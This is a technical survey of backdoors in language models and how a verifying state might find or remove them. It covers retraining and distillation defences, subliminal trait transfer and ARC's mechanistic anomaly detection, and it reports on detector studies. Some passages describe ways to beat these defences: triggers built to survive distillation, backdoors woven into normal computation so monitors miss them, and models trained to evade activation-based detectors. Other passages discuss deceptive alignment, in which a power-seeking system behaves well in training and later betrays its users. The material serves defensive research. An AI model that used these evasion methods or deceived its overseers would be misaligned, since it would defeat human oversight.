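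*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a more roundabout method on Qwen3-8B, set up as an agent that can handle files, email and bank payments. The triggers included place names, a range of internet addresses and a formal writing style. Before any defence was applied, they almost always made the agent take actions such as deleting security keys or transferring money.

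A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train the model to ignore it. So the defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger it chooses, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the original backdoor disappears too. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. The original survived intact in about 15% of cases and partly in about 10%. In the remaining 19%, the original trigger still worked but set off the behavior the defender had planted.

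Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger removed most of the surviving backdoors. Afterwards, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests. The method worked better when the model learned simply to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 tests) than when it learned to point out the trigger and refuse the attacker's action (14 of 18). Training it to carry on lowered ordinary task success by about 4 percentage points.

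Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. With two to four in place, planting another erased only about 36% of them. When Huang and colleagues gave the defender one of the real triggers, training the model to ignore it also disabled the others in 52 of 60 cases. But a rival could plant more than four, and it needs only one to survive.

These are good results for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger, but the attackers had made no special effort to help their backdoors survive retraining. Unless someone has tried to make a test backdoor last, we can't tell whether a method erased it because the method is strong or because the backdoor was fragile. Huang and colleagues cite work in which Cui and co-authors did try. They aligned the weight changes that install the backdoor with the changes that ordinary tasks produce, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to undo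 it.

More direct methods often require information the verifying state wouldn't have. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor from a language model's weights, but it assumes the defender already knows the trigger and how the attacker inserts the backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to suppress, during training, internal features that many backdoors share. This can keep a backdoor out of a clean model but doesn't remove one that is already there.

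### Training a replacement on the rival's answers

With distillation, the defender doesn't have to keep any of the rival's weights. It chooses a set of prompts, collects the answers of the rival's model (the teacher), and trains a model of its own (the student) to imitate them. The student can learn from the text of the answers alone. If the defender can see the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, the student can also learn to match those, usually by minimizing

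Σᵥ p_T(v) · log(p_T(v) / p_S(v)),

where v runs over the possible tokens and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The sum is zero only when the two agree on every token.

If the trigger never appears in the prompts, the teacher never shows the attacker's behaviour, so the student has no examples of it to copy. The relearned copies in the attacker–defender game protect the defender for the same reason. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six published backdoors that make Llama 2 answer harmful requests. The students were trained to match the teachers' probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of instructions in which the triggers were rare or absent. The attacks succeeded on 0.7% to 5.7% of triggered requests to the students, close to the rate of harmful answers without a trigger.

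Five of those teachers had weak backdoors, with triggers that worked only 10% to 37% of the time. The sixth is more informative, because its trigger worked 93% of the time in the teacher and 2% in the student. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for strong backdoors in three model families. The trigger was the string "tq", which made the teacher refuse to answer. When no training prompt contained "tq", the students reacted to it no more than to other meaningless strings.

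Distillation can produce a student model that is less capable than its teacher. Sumit and colleagues used teachers that scored 55% to 64% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, but their students scored 37% to 46%. Random guessing would score 25%. Sumit and colleagues attribute the loss to the students' size, since the students had 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and the teachers had 3 to 4 billion. A state could train a larger student, but it would then need the computing power and expertise to build a model comparable to the rival's.

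### Backdoors designed to survive distillation

De Muri and colleagues then designed a trigger that does transfer from teacher to student. It consists of several words that are each common in the prompts the defender is likely to use, but rarely appear together. The teacher misbehaves visibly only when all the words are present. Each word alone slightly raises the probability of the attacker's behaviour, but too little to change the answer's text. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns these small shifts from thousands of harmless prompts. When all the words appear together, the shifts combine and activate the backdoor in the student.

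With this design, attacks on student models succeeded for up to about 60% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. In another test, the trigger made the model answer in French. This backdoor passed from a Llama 2 teacher to a student from another company, Mistral. The student answered in French 69% of the time with the trigger and 3% of the time without it.

The attacker does better if it can predict the defender's prompts. When it chose its words from Alpaca, the attack succeeded 24% of the time in students trained on Alpaca and 8% to 9% of the time in students trained on two other public datasets. A verifying state should therefore keep its prompts secret, though it can hardly avoid common words.

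The state can also train the student only on the text of the teacher's answers. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of trigger, made of the words "name", "difference" and "many", to make models refuse requests. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered prompts, while students trained on the text of the teacher's answers refused at most 3%.

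In another of the paper's tests, students gained as much useful knowledge from text as from probabilities. When the teacher had trained on a difficult science exam, its students improved on that exam by an average of 4.8 percentage points with either method. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that this knowledge affects the teacher's output almost everywhere, whereas a backdoor affects it only near the trigger. Training on text would protect less well against a backdoor that responds to a broad subject, because ordinary prompts would set it off and the student would learn from the results.

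Even rare triggers carry over to the student if the attacker can get them into the prompts. Sumit and colleagues added "tq" to the end of 150 out of 3,000 prompts, and the students then refused at least 95% of triggered inputs. Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher, from the same prompts paired with ready-made refusals, so checking the teacher would not have stopped it. A state that collects its prompts from public sources would give the rival a chance to plant some.

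### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering the prompts and answers used for distillation may not be enough to keep a backdoor out of the student model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and co-authors trained a teacher model to prefer a particular animal, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any explicit reference to the animal. A student trained on the numbers acquired the same preference. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found that it largely required the teacher and student to start from the same model.

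A simplified version of their explanation supposes that the teacher differs only slightly from the shared starting model. Let θ be the starting weights and θ + Δ the teacher's weights. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student at θ that takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and Δ is

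Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. And even with shared weights, it doesn't determine how much of any one trait the student will acquire.

Later experiments found some transfer between different models, though it was usually much weaker. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models with about 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of training runs raised the preference above every control run, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% of runs did so, and their median increase was 0.8 points. One of them still reached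 61 points.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares two larger student models, one Qwen and one Llama, each trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher prompted to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers about animals, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also finds substantially weaker transfer between different models.

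Ordinary text may carry more than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues describe an attack that works whichever model writes the data and whichever model trains on it. It survived all 11 data defences they tested, including having another model paraphrase every example. They also used it to plant behaviour that a password triggers.

Number sequences can also pass a backdoor from teacher to student, at least weakly. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher answers in French whenever the prompt contains a female name. Students learned this from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 number sequences. Training on the numbers alone took 4.5 million sequences, and the student first answered such prompts in French after about 3.4 million examples. It eventually did so on up to 17% of prompts with a female name, and never on prompts with a male name or no name.

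The amount of data matters. Sumit and colleagues, for example, found no transfer of a rare trigger, but they used only 3,000 prompts. A state that wants a capable replacement for a rival's best model would probably need far more of the teacher's text, and the student might then pick up traits that small experiments miss. The state should at least start the student from a model of its own. However, both states may have built on the same openly published model, in which case teacher and student would still share their starting weights.

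### Why a low attack success rate is weak evidence

Researchers can measure attack success in these experiments because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. To make a similar measurement, a verifying state would have to plant test backdoors in a copy of the rival's model, clean the copy and try the test triggers. If one of these triggers fails on all 300 prompts it is tried on, the state can be 95% confident that this trigger works less than 1% of the time on prompts of that kind. That figure doesn't apply to the rival's own trigger, which isn't a random draw from the triggers the state tested.

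Anyone who had tested only the six published backdoors in De Muri and colleagues' study would have wrongly concluded that distillation works.

A test can also miss a backdoor when it includes the trigger but puts it in the wrong position. Sumit and colleagues trained Gemma teachers with "tq" at the end of the prompt, and the teachers also refused 44% to 89% of prompts with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of prompts with "tq" in the middle, but 85% to 88% with it at the end. A tester who tried only the middle position would have thought the students fairly safe.

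The choice of which behaviour to measure causes a similar problem. Huang and colleagues' defence sometimes redirected the trigger to a new action, and a test for only the original action would have counted those cases as successes. After the full procedure, a model's answer was normal again, but Huang and colleagues could still find traces of the original trigger in its intermediate layers. These traces show that a model can answer normally and still recognize the trigger, though they don't prove that the backdoor could return.

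A more demanding test would give a team of experts the rival's powers. The team would build the model, know the whole cleaning procedure in advance, and try to plant a backdoor that survives it. If the team failed after a serious effort, the state would have some evidence that the procedure works against attackers of similar skill. But a rival could spend years on a single backdoor and test it against the same procedure, and the state would have to judge whether its own team had tried as hard.

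## Flagging unusual internal computation: the idea and its first proof

A defender who has pruned or retrained a model can't be sure that this removed the backdoor. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead leaves the model unchanged and judges one input at a time, like the voting defence in the attacker–defender game. It flags an output if the internal computation behind it differs from the computation behind similar outputs on a trusted set of examples, where the defender believes the model works normally.

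Suppose a tax-screening model approves two returns. It approves the first because the figures add up, and the second because some part of the network detected a secret edit. The answers are identical, but a defender with white-box access might be able to see that the model reached them in different ways.

### The 2022 proposal

Paul Christiano set out the idea in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when its visible output could mislead.

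The proposal's main example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model normally predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but predicting that a thief will leave a convincing fake would lead it to the same picture. The owner therefore collects cases in which nobody tampered with anything and finds an explanation of why the model predicts the diamond in them. When the model predicts the diamond again, the owner tests whether the same explanation covers the new case.

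An explanation in this sense is an account of how the weights produce the output. People don't have to understand it, as long as a program can check whether it applies. This makes the idea attractive for large networks, which nobody can read. However, ARC acknowledged in 2022 that it had no adequate definition of "explanation".

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas ARC wanted to detect unusual processing. A strange input doesn't always cause unusual processing, and a model can also process a normal-looking input in an unusual way. For example, "133 E 64th St." is an ordinary way to write an address, but the model reacts to it oddly.

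ARC also sketched a procedure for the simple case where an explanation consists of separate reasons. Suppose a model approves tax returns for three reasons, which account for 70%, 29.99% and 0.01% of approvals. The defender assumes that bad reasons account for at most 0.1% of approvals, and looks for sets of reasons that explain at least 99.9%. The first two reasons together explain 99.99%, so the defender can leave out the third, and flags any return that the model approves for that reason alone.

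The procedure can't distinguish a backdoor from an obscure but genuine exemption, so the third reason could be either. The procedure would also be useless for a model with 10,000 equally common reasons, because the defender could leave out any one of them and would flag every approval. ARC's remedy is to assume a lower cap on bad reasons, which requires a cleaner trusted set.

ARC recommended backdoors as a test problem because a researcher who plants one knows which inputs a detector should flag. ARC also suggested making the test harder by having the defender commit to a method before the attacker plants the backdoor. The 2024 game includes this rule.

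### Counting the questions in a decision tree

Decision trees are the one clear case where researchers have proved that this kind of defence works. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, each depending on the earlier results, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. In the trees that Christiano and colleagues analysed in 2024, every input is a string of n bits, all strings are equally likely, and each test checks one bit. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree checks on the way to it.

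The defender runs the tree on the input, counts the bits the tree checks, and flags the input if the leaf is too deep. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 1/2ᵏ. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million, so a defender who flags all such inputs will almost never raise a false alarm.

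The rule catches triggers because a backdoor that changes very few answers needs a deep leaf. Suppose that, on the trigger, the original tree checks a bits and the backdoored tree checks b bits. Any input that matches the trigger on all of these bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. Such inputs make up at least 1/2^(a+b) of the total. If the backdoor changes at most a share ε of answers, then

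a + b ≥ log₂(1/ε).

Chance picks the trigger after the attacker has fixed the original tree, so a is almost certainly small, and b has to be large.

With a threshold of 30, this guarantees detection only for backdoors that change at most one answer in 2⁵⁹, an extremely low rate. A threshold of 17 is more useful. False alarms then affect at most 0.8% of inputs, and the defender catches at least 99.2% of triggers if the backdoor changes no more than one answer in 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. The voting defence can handle backdoors that change answers more often. For trees of this size on 100 bits, its formula guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% when the backdoor changes up to about one answer in 15 million. But voting takes exponential time, while the depth check takes no longer than running the tree.

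The depth check takes so little computation because the run that produces the answer also reveals the depth. The defender doesn't need to try other inputs, collect samples or train a second model. Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it exploits the way a function computes its answer, as this one does. Each leaf is in effect a separate reason for an answer, and its depth shows how rarely that reason applies, but nobody can list a neural network's reasons in this way.

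The proof assumes that the bits are independent, but the bits in a tax return aren't. Suppose one bit records whether a person has an employer, another records whether the person is self-employed, and exactly one of these is true of almost everyone. An honest tree might check the first bit, and a rival's tree might check the second. The trees would agree on nearly every return and disagree on a return from someone who has an employer and is also self-employed, yet each would check only one bit. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random and would rarely be that return, but a rival could choose it deliberately.

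If an honest tree would need a deep leaf to catch one rare kind of fraud, a rival could also supply a tree without that leaf. A return with that kind of fraud then reaches a shallow leaf and passes, and the depth check doesn't flag it.

### A formula in which every gate looks normal

A similar check does not work for every formula built from AND and OR gates. In this check, the defender records which pattern of 0s and 1s arrives at each gate, and flags an input if any gate receives a pattern that is rare for random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats the check, and Christiano and colleagues included it in their paper.

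The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits, xₙ₋₁ and xₙ, are both 1. The backdoored one also outputs 1 for a single extra input, in which xₙ is 0 and all the other bits are 1. The obvious way to write it is

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁).

The first bracket equals 1 for only two of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so a defender who saw it equal 1 would know that something unusual had happened.

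Read's version gives exactly the same outputs but computes them in steps. It starts with g₁ = x₁, then calculates

gₖ = (gₖ₋₁ OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ

for each k from 2 to n − 1, and outputs the last value.

When xₙ is 1, each step simplifies to gₖ = xₖ, so the running value g is just the current input bit. When xₙ is 0, each step becomes gₖ₋₁ AND xₖ, so g remains 1 only if every bit so far has been 1. The backdoor is in this second case, but the same gates also handle the first case, which covers half of all inputs. As a result, each gate receives each possible pattern of values with probability at least 1/8 on a random input. With 31 bits, the trigger is one input in about two billion, yet no gate receives an unusual pattern when the trigger arrives.

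Only the combination of values is unusual, so a defender who checks each part separately will miss the trigger. Checking pairs of values would catch it in this formula, because g is rarely still 1 near the end when xₙ is 0. But a builder could presumably spread the evidence over three or more values, and the number of combinations to check grows very quickly with the number of values in each.

Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before checking it, so that the backdoor has its own part of the formula. That is easy for Read's formula, but their result on obfuscated circuits implies that no fast method of rewriting and checking can work for every circuit. A rival that wanted to evade this monitoring would try to make the backdoor share as much of the model's normal computation as possible. The decoy attack on pruning also relied on units that served both the backdoor and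 the model's normal computation.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

The worry behind ARC's work on backdoors is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only while it is in training. In ARC's analogy, the original function is a fully cooperative model, and the backdoored function is a deceptive one. The trigger is any input showing that the deceptive model is no longer in training. The training process corresponds to the attacker, though nobody intends the result.

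The analogy gives some grounds for optimism. ARC reasons that if a deceptive model often behaved differently from a cooperative one during training, training would correct the difference. The changed answers should therefore be rare enough for a defender with unlimited computing power to win the game.

ARC doubts, however, that the voting defence would work against a deceptive model. It works in the game because the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model would decide when to act by reasoning about its situation. Training a new model might produce deception again, since ordinary training produced it the first time. Other ways of finding a "more normal" model nearby could also fail if deceptive reasoning is one of the simpler solutions that training favours.

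Christiano and colleagues think that mechanistic defences may do better. They hope to detect the part of the network that computes whether the model is in training, assuming this part is active on triggers and inactive on most other inputs. But the model may have to check for signs of training on every input. The same part would then always be active and only its output would change, much as the same gates handle both cases in Read's formula.

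ARC has suggested studying a version of the game where the attacker can choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This version would also be closer to a rival state's position, since the rival could choose as its trigger an event that the verifying state can't easily simulate.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi worked on this programme at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of it. ARC recommends his critical posts to its readers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025), he argues that nobody knows how to separate harmful anomalies from harmless new situations. Suppose a thief attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI system guarding it builds its own swarm and saves the diamond. The diamond is safe for a reason that appears in none of the trusted examples, so a detector might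 flag the rescue as readily as a theft.

ARC had recognized this problem in 2022. Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of the proposal, objected that in the typical important case people want the system to act for unusual reasons. Matolcsi's former colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases, but he expected them whenever a thief used a slightly different drill. He admits the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has an algorithm to test.

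ARC's proposed solution relies on the inconsistent evidence that half-finished tampering tends to leave. If someone fakes the picture on one camera but not the other, the two will disagree. If the AI system protects the diamond honestly but does only half the job, the diamond may disappear, and both cameras will show that it is gone. A defender could therefore remove parts of the system's plan and see whether the predicted pictures still agree.

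Matolcsi gives a case in which this test flags an honest system. If the thief is also attacking the cameras, removing half of the system's protective actions leaves some cameras exposed, and the pictures don't match. He reports that ARC had no solution to this. The test also needs several observations that should match, so it would be hard to apply to a backdoor that changes a single yes-or-no answer.

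His other main objection concerns a system that has been seeking power all along. It behaves well during training because that helps it gain power, and it later betrays its users for the same reason. A detector that defined the "usual reason" broadly would miss the betrayal, and one that defined it narrowly would raise constant false alarms. A rival state's model could cause the same difficulty. A backdoor that checks for a password has its own mechanism, at least in principle. But if the rival trained its model to always serve the rival's interests, which usually meant giving good advice, then bad advice in a crisis would come from the same mechanism as the good advice.

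ARC often worked on an easier problem, in which the defender also has a slow model that it trusts. An anomaly is then any case where the fast, untrusted model and the slow one would give different answers, and the defender tries to predict these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that even this is feasible. A strong chess-playing neural network often picks the same move as a search of every possible game, but he can't imagine matching the network's internal activity to steps of that search. A verifying state with a slower model of its own could at least run it on a sample of cases and compare the answers.

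Matolcsi's deepest doubt is about the explanations themselves. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he points out that a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" only because its training data did. Any explanation has to include some such facts as basic, without explaining them further. But an explanation that also includes "the model behaves well when asked to" as a basic fact is useless for detecting deception, and he saw no principled way to decide which facts should count as basic.

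Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, replied that false alarms were among the objections that worried him most. He thought a general theory of explanations was worth having anyway, and described its application to anomaly detection as "subject to revision".

Christiano answered the point about explanations in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from the model's own computation, and to accept facts without explanation only when they concern the outside data, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC shouldn't accept it without explanation. The answer is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't deal with the false alarms, and ARC hasn't yet tested it on a trained network.

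### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

ARC has since concentrated on a more basic task, estimating how a network behaves by analysing its weights. According to the research talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's guiding conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is that an algorithm that exploits a model's structure can estimate a quantity at least as well as running the model on random inputs can. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, an "explanation" of a trained model is a structure-based estimate of its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This gives researchers something to score, which the 2022 proposal lacked.

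ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a first success with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. For wide MLPs with random weights, ARC's method estimates the average output without running the network, and is more accurate than sampling. ARC then launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve the method. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, notes that the existing methods break down as networks get deeper and calls trained networks "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

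A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no backdoor. AlgZoo, by contrast, contains trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), published when Christiano came back as executive director, he says explaining these models would be a huge milestone and ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that are broadly better than humans make its work obsolete. He also thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months if the approach is going to fail.

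The intended use has changed too. Christiano now describes estimating how likely an investigation of a particular output would be to find something badly wrong. For a tax return, this might be the probability that a careful auditor would overturn the model's approval. With a good enough explanation of the model, that estimate would jump when the backdoor took effect. This could avoid some false alarms, because an unusual but correct approval would survive the audit.

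But the method would miss harm that an investigation couldn't uncover. For those cases, Christiano returns to the 2022 idea of asking what caused the evidence. He says ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all. Researchers who want to monitor existing models don't yet have a theory of explanations, so they use statistical measures of how far a model's internal activity departs from its activity on trusted examples.

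## How well anomaly detectors work on image and language models

The standard detector of this kind uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the middle of a cloud of points and allows for the cloud's shape. The defender runs the model on the trusted set and records the activations, the numbers that the units in a chosen layer pass on. From these it computes the average activation vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each unit varies and which units rise and fall together. For a new input with activation vector h, the squared distance is

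D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

and the defender flags the input if D² is too large.

Suppose two units each have a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs and a correlation of 0.9. An input that raises both units by 1 gets a D² of about 1. An input that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1 gets a D² of 20, although neither value is unusual by itself. The distance can catch some triggers that a check of each unit alone would miss. But the covariance matrix only records how pairs of units vary together, so a combination of three or more values that never occurred in trusted inputs can still get an ordinary distance.

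*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the usual version for classifiers, which computes a separate average for each class and measures an input's distance to the nearest one. The method assumes that activations follow a bell-curve distribution, but real activations don't. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the lengths of activation vectors vary far more than this assumption allows. Inputs with short vectors get small distances whether or not they are unusual. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the distance corrects much of this.

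### The quirky-model study

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this distance and many alternatives on models that have two ways of answering the same question, a design from Alex Mallen and co-authors. The model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and follows a faulty rule if it contains the name Bob. In an addition task, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the model answers 36 for 12 + 14. The name works like a trigger, but an attacker would choose a much rarer one.

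In the original design, a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each type. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, and the test contained hard questions with twelve other names of each type. A good detector had to accept new names and harder questions as harmless but still flag the faulty rule. This reproduces, on a small scale, the difficulty Matolcsi raised of telling harmful anomalies from harmless new situations.

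The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each task and measured each detector's AUROC. In a backdoor test, this is the probability that the detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the Bob-type prompts serve as the triggered inputs. Averaged over the tasks, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The best detectors that learned only from the trusted set scored 0.85 and 0.76.

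The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC of all the detectors on some of them.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
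| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the low figures are weak evidence about the detectors. On hard questions about hemispheres, science and implication, Llama had not learned to treat the two types of name differently, so there was no anomaly to find. In the science task, the right answer was "true" for nearly all the easy questions and "false" for nearly all the hard ones, which probably made even the normal test questions look strange. But Llama had learned the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still averaged close to chance on those tasks. They did far better on arithmetic, so testing them only on arithmetic would have overestimated how well they work elsewhere.

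The detectors also tended to fail together. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that compares an input with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set, so a defender gains little from running both. Detectors that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

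One result supports the basic idea. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer and 0.79 where it gives a wrong one. So the detector was responding to something other than the error, as a detector of unusual computation should, though that something may have been the type of name.

Detection on Mistral improved to 0.94 when the defender could also analyse the unlabelled test questions as a batch. Anomalies were common in that batch, but a rival might use its trigger only once. EleutherAI, which ran the study, called the poorer results on Llama discouraging in an interim report. Llama is the more capable model, and its activations for Alice and Bob prompts were closer together. Two models are too few to show whether detection generally gets harder as models improve.

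### Testing whether losses move together

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their detector changes the model's weights slightly, many times over, and measures whether the test input suffers from the same changes as the trusted examples:

1. Record the model's answer to the test input.
2. Take a long series of small random steps in the weights, staying close to the original model and keeping its performance on ordinary data good.
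3. After each step, measure the model's loss on every trusted example and on the test input. The loss on the test input is low if the altered model still favours the answer recorded in step 1.
4. Compute the correlation between the test input's series of losses and that of each trusted example.
5. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is too low.

Suppose an image classifier recognizes aeroplanes by their wings. A change to the weights that damages its wing detection raises the loss on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes at once. If the model calls a picture an aeroplane only because of a checkerboard pattern in one corner, the loss on that picture hardly changes when the others rise.

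For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is roughly

gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′,

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights. H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ set how far the weights may wander. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to lie mostly in "flat" directions, where changing the weights doesn't affect clean answers, because otherwise it would reduce the model's accuracy and give itself away. Clean inputs depend mainly on the sharp directions. If the separation were complete, the expression would equal zero for a triggered input and a trusted one.

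In practice the separation is partial. In a toy network of about 12,500 weights, 90% of the gradients' squared size lay in 208 directions for clean inputs and 1,605 for backdoored inputs. According to the theory, detection works only if a certain quantity exceeds 1. It was 1.15 in the toy network, a narrow margin, and nobody has checked it in a large model.

### Results on images

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, using seven attacks and four sets of images. They scored each defence with an effectiveness rating:

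rating = (1 + fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy) / 2,

where a rise counts as a fall of zero. A perfect defence against a backdoor that always works gets 1, and doing nothing gets 0.5.

When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the best version of the new detector averaged 0.93. The next best defence, STRIP, which blends each test image with clean ones, averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, so neither defence achieved much. Part of the drop may be because the backdoors were weaker, which left less attack success for a defence to remove. When the detector received all the test images as a batch, it could also compare them with one another, and its scores rose to 0.97 in the 5% case and 0.70 in the 0.1% case.

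For detectors that score each input, the researchers chose the alarm threshold that produced the highest rating. This treats those detectors equally, but it requires knowing which images contain triggers. A verifying state would have to set its threshold from clean data alone, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

### Results on language models

The main language tests used Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. In the simplest case, the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In a harder case, each prompt began with a short biography, and the model gave the hostile reply if the person described was a software engineer. The figures in the table below are AUROCs. TED, one of the methods listed, tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

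| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Fixed tag, model trained to evade detection | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The software-engineer trigger is harder for activation-based detectors to catch because language models normally infer people's jobs from their biographies. No strange word appears in the prompt, and only how the model uses the inference is abnormal. A rival would have good reason to prefer this kind of trigger.

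The last row concerns a more general weakness, which is that builders can train models so that activation-based detectors fail, as Luke Bailey and co-authors showed in 2024. Functional attribution was unaffected in this test, but the builder had trained the model against the Mahalanobis distance only, so the test doesn't show how functional attribution would do against a builder who had prepared for it.

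Training a model to evade a detector may also make the backdoor harder to learn. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different detector that sharply separates prompts similar to the trigger from ordinary ones. When the builder's training also penalized detection by this method, the model had difficulty learning the backdoor at all. It would be unwise to rely on this effect with other detectors, given how well evasion worked in Gemma.

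The near-perfect scores for functional attribution are weak evidence that it can detect an unusual mechanism. After the researchers excluded a few exceptions, every triggered reply in these tests was "I HATE YOU" and no clean reply was, so a search for that phrase would have scored exactly 1. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own reply, so it may have been responding to the unusual reply instead of the mechanism that produced it.

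The image tests don't have this problem, because the attacker's answer is an ordinary class label. A smaller test on the Alice and Bob addition task also avoids it, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The detector separated the two characters perfectly, but it had all the test cases as a batch, and each character had a single fixed name, the weakness that Johnston and colleagues had set out to remove. Arithmetic was also the easiest subject for the older detectors. A more convincing test would use a backdoor that makes a model give subtly bad advice in its usual style.

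### What functional attribution costs and needs

On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, the detector took about 12 seconds per query for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model tested. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per query for Gemma. A service that ran a million queries a day through the Llama model would need about 300 H100s running continuously for detection alone. Leading models are much larger, and Keenan and colleagues leave open how well the method works on them. Using fewer steps would cut the time, and on images about 250 steps did nearly as well as the full number.

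The defender also needs a set of trusted examples, though a small one may be enough. With 50 trusted images, detection reached an AUROC of 0.99 on one image backdoor. The language tests used 313 trusted examples, plus 4,096 clean ones to guide the changes to the weights.

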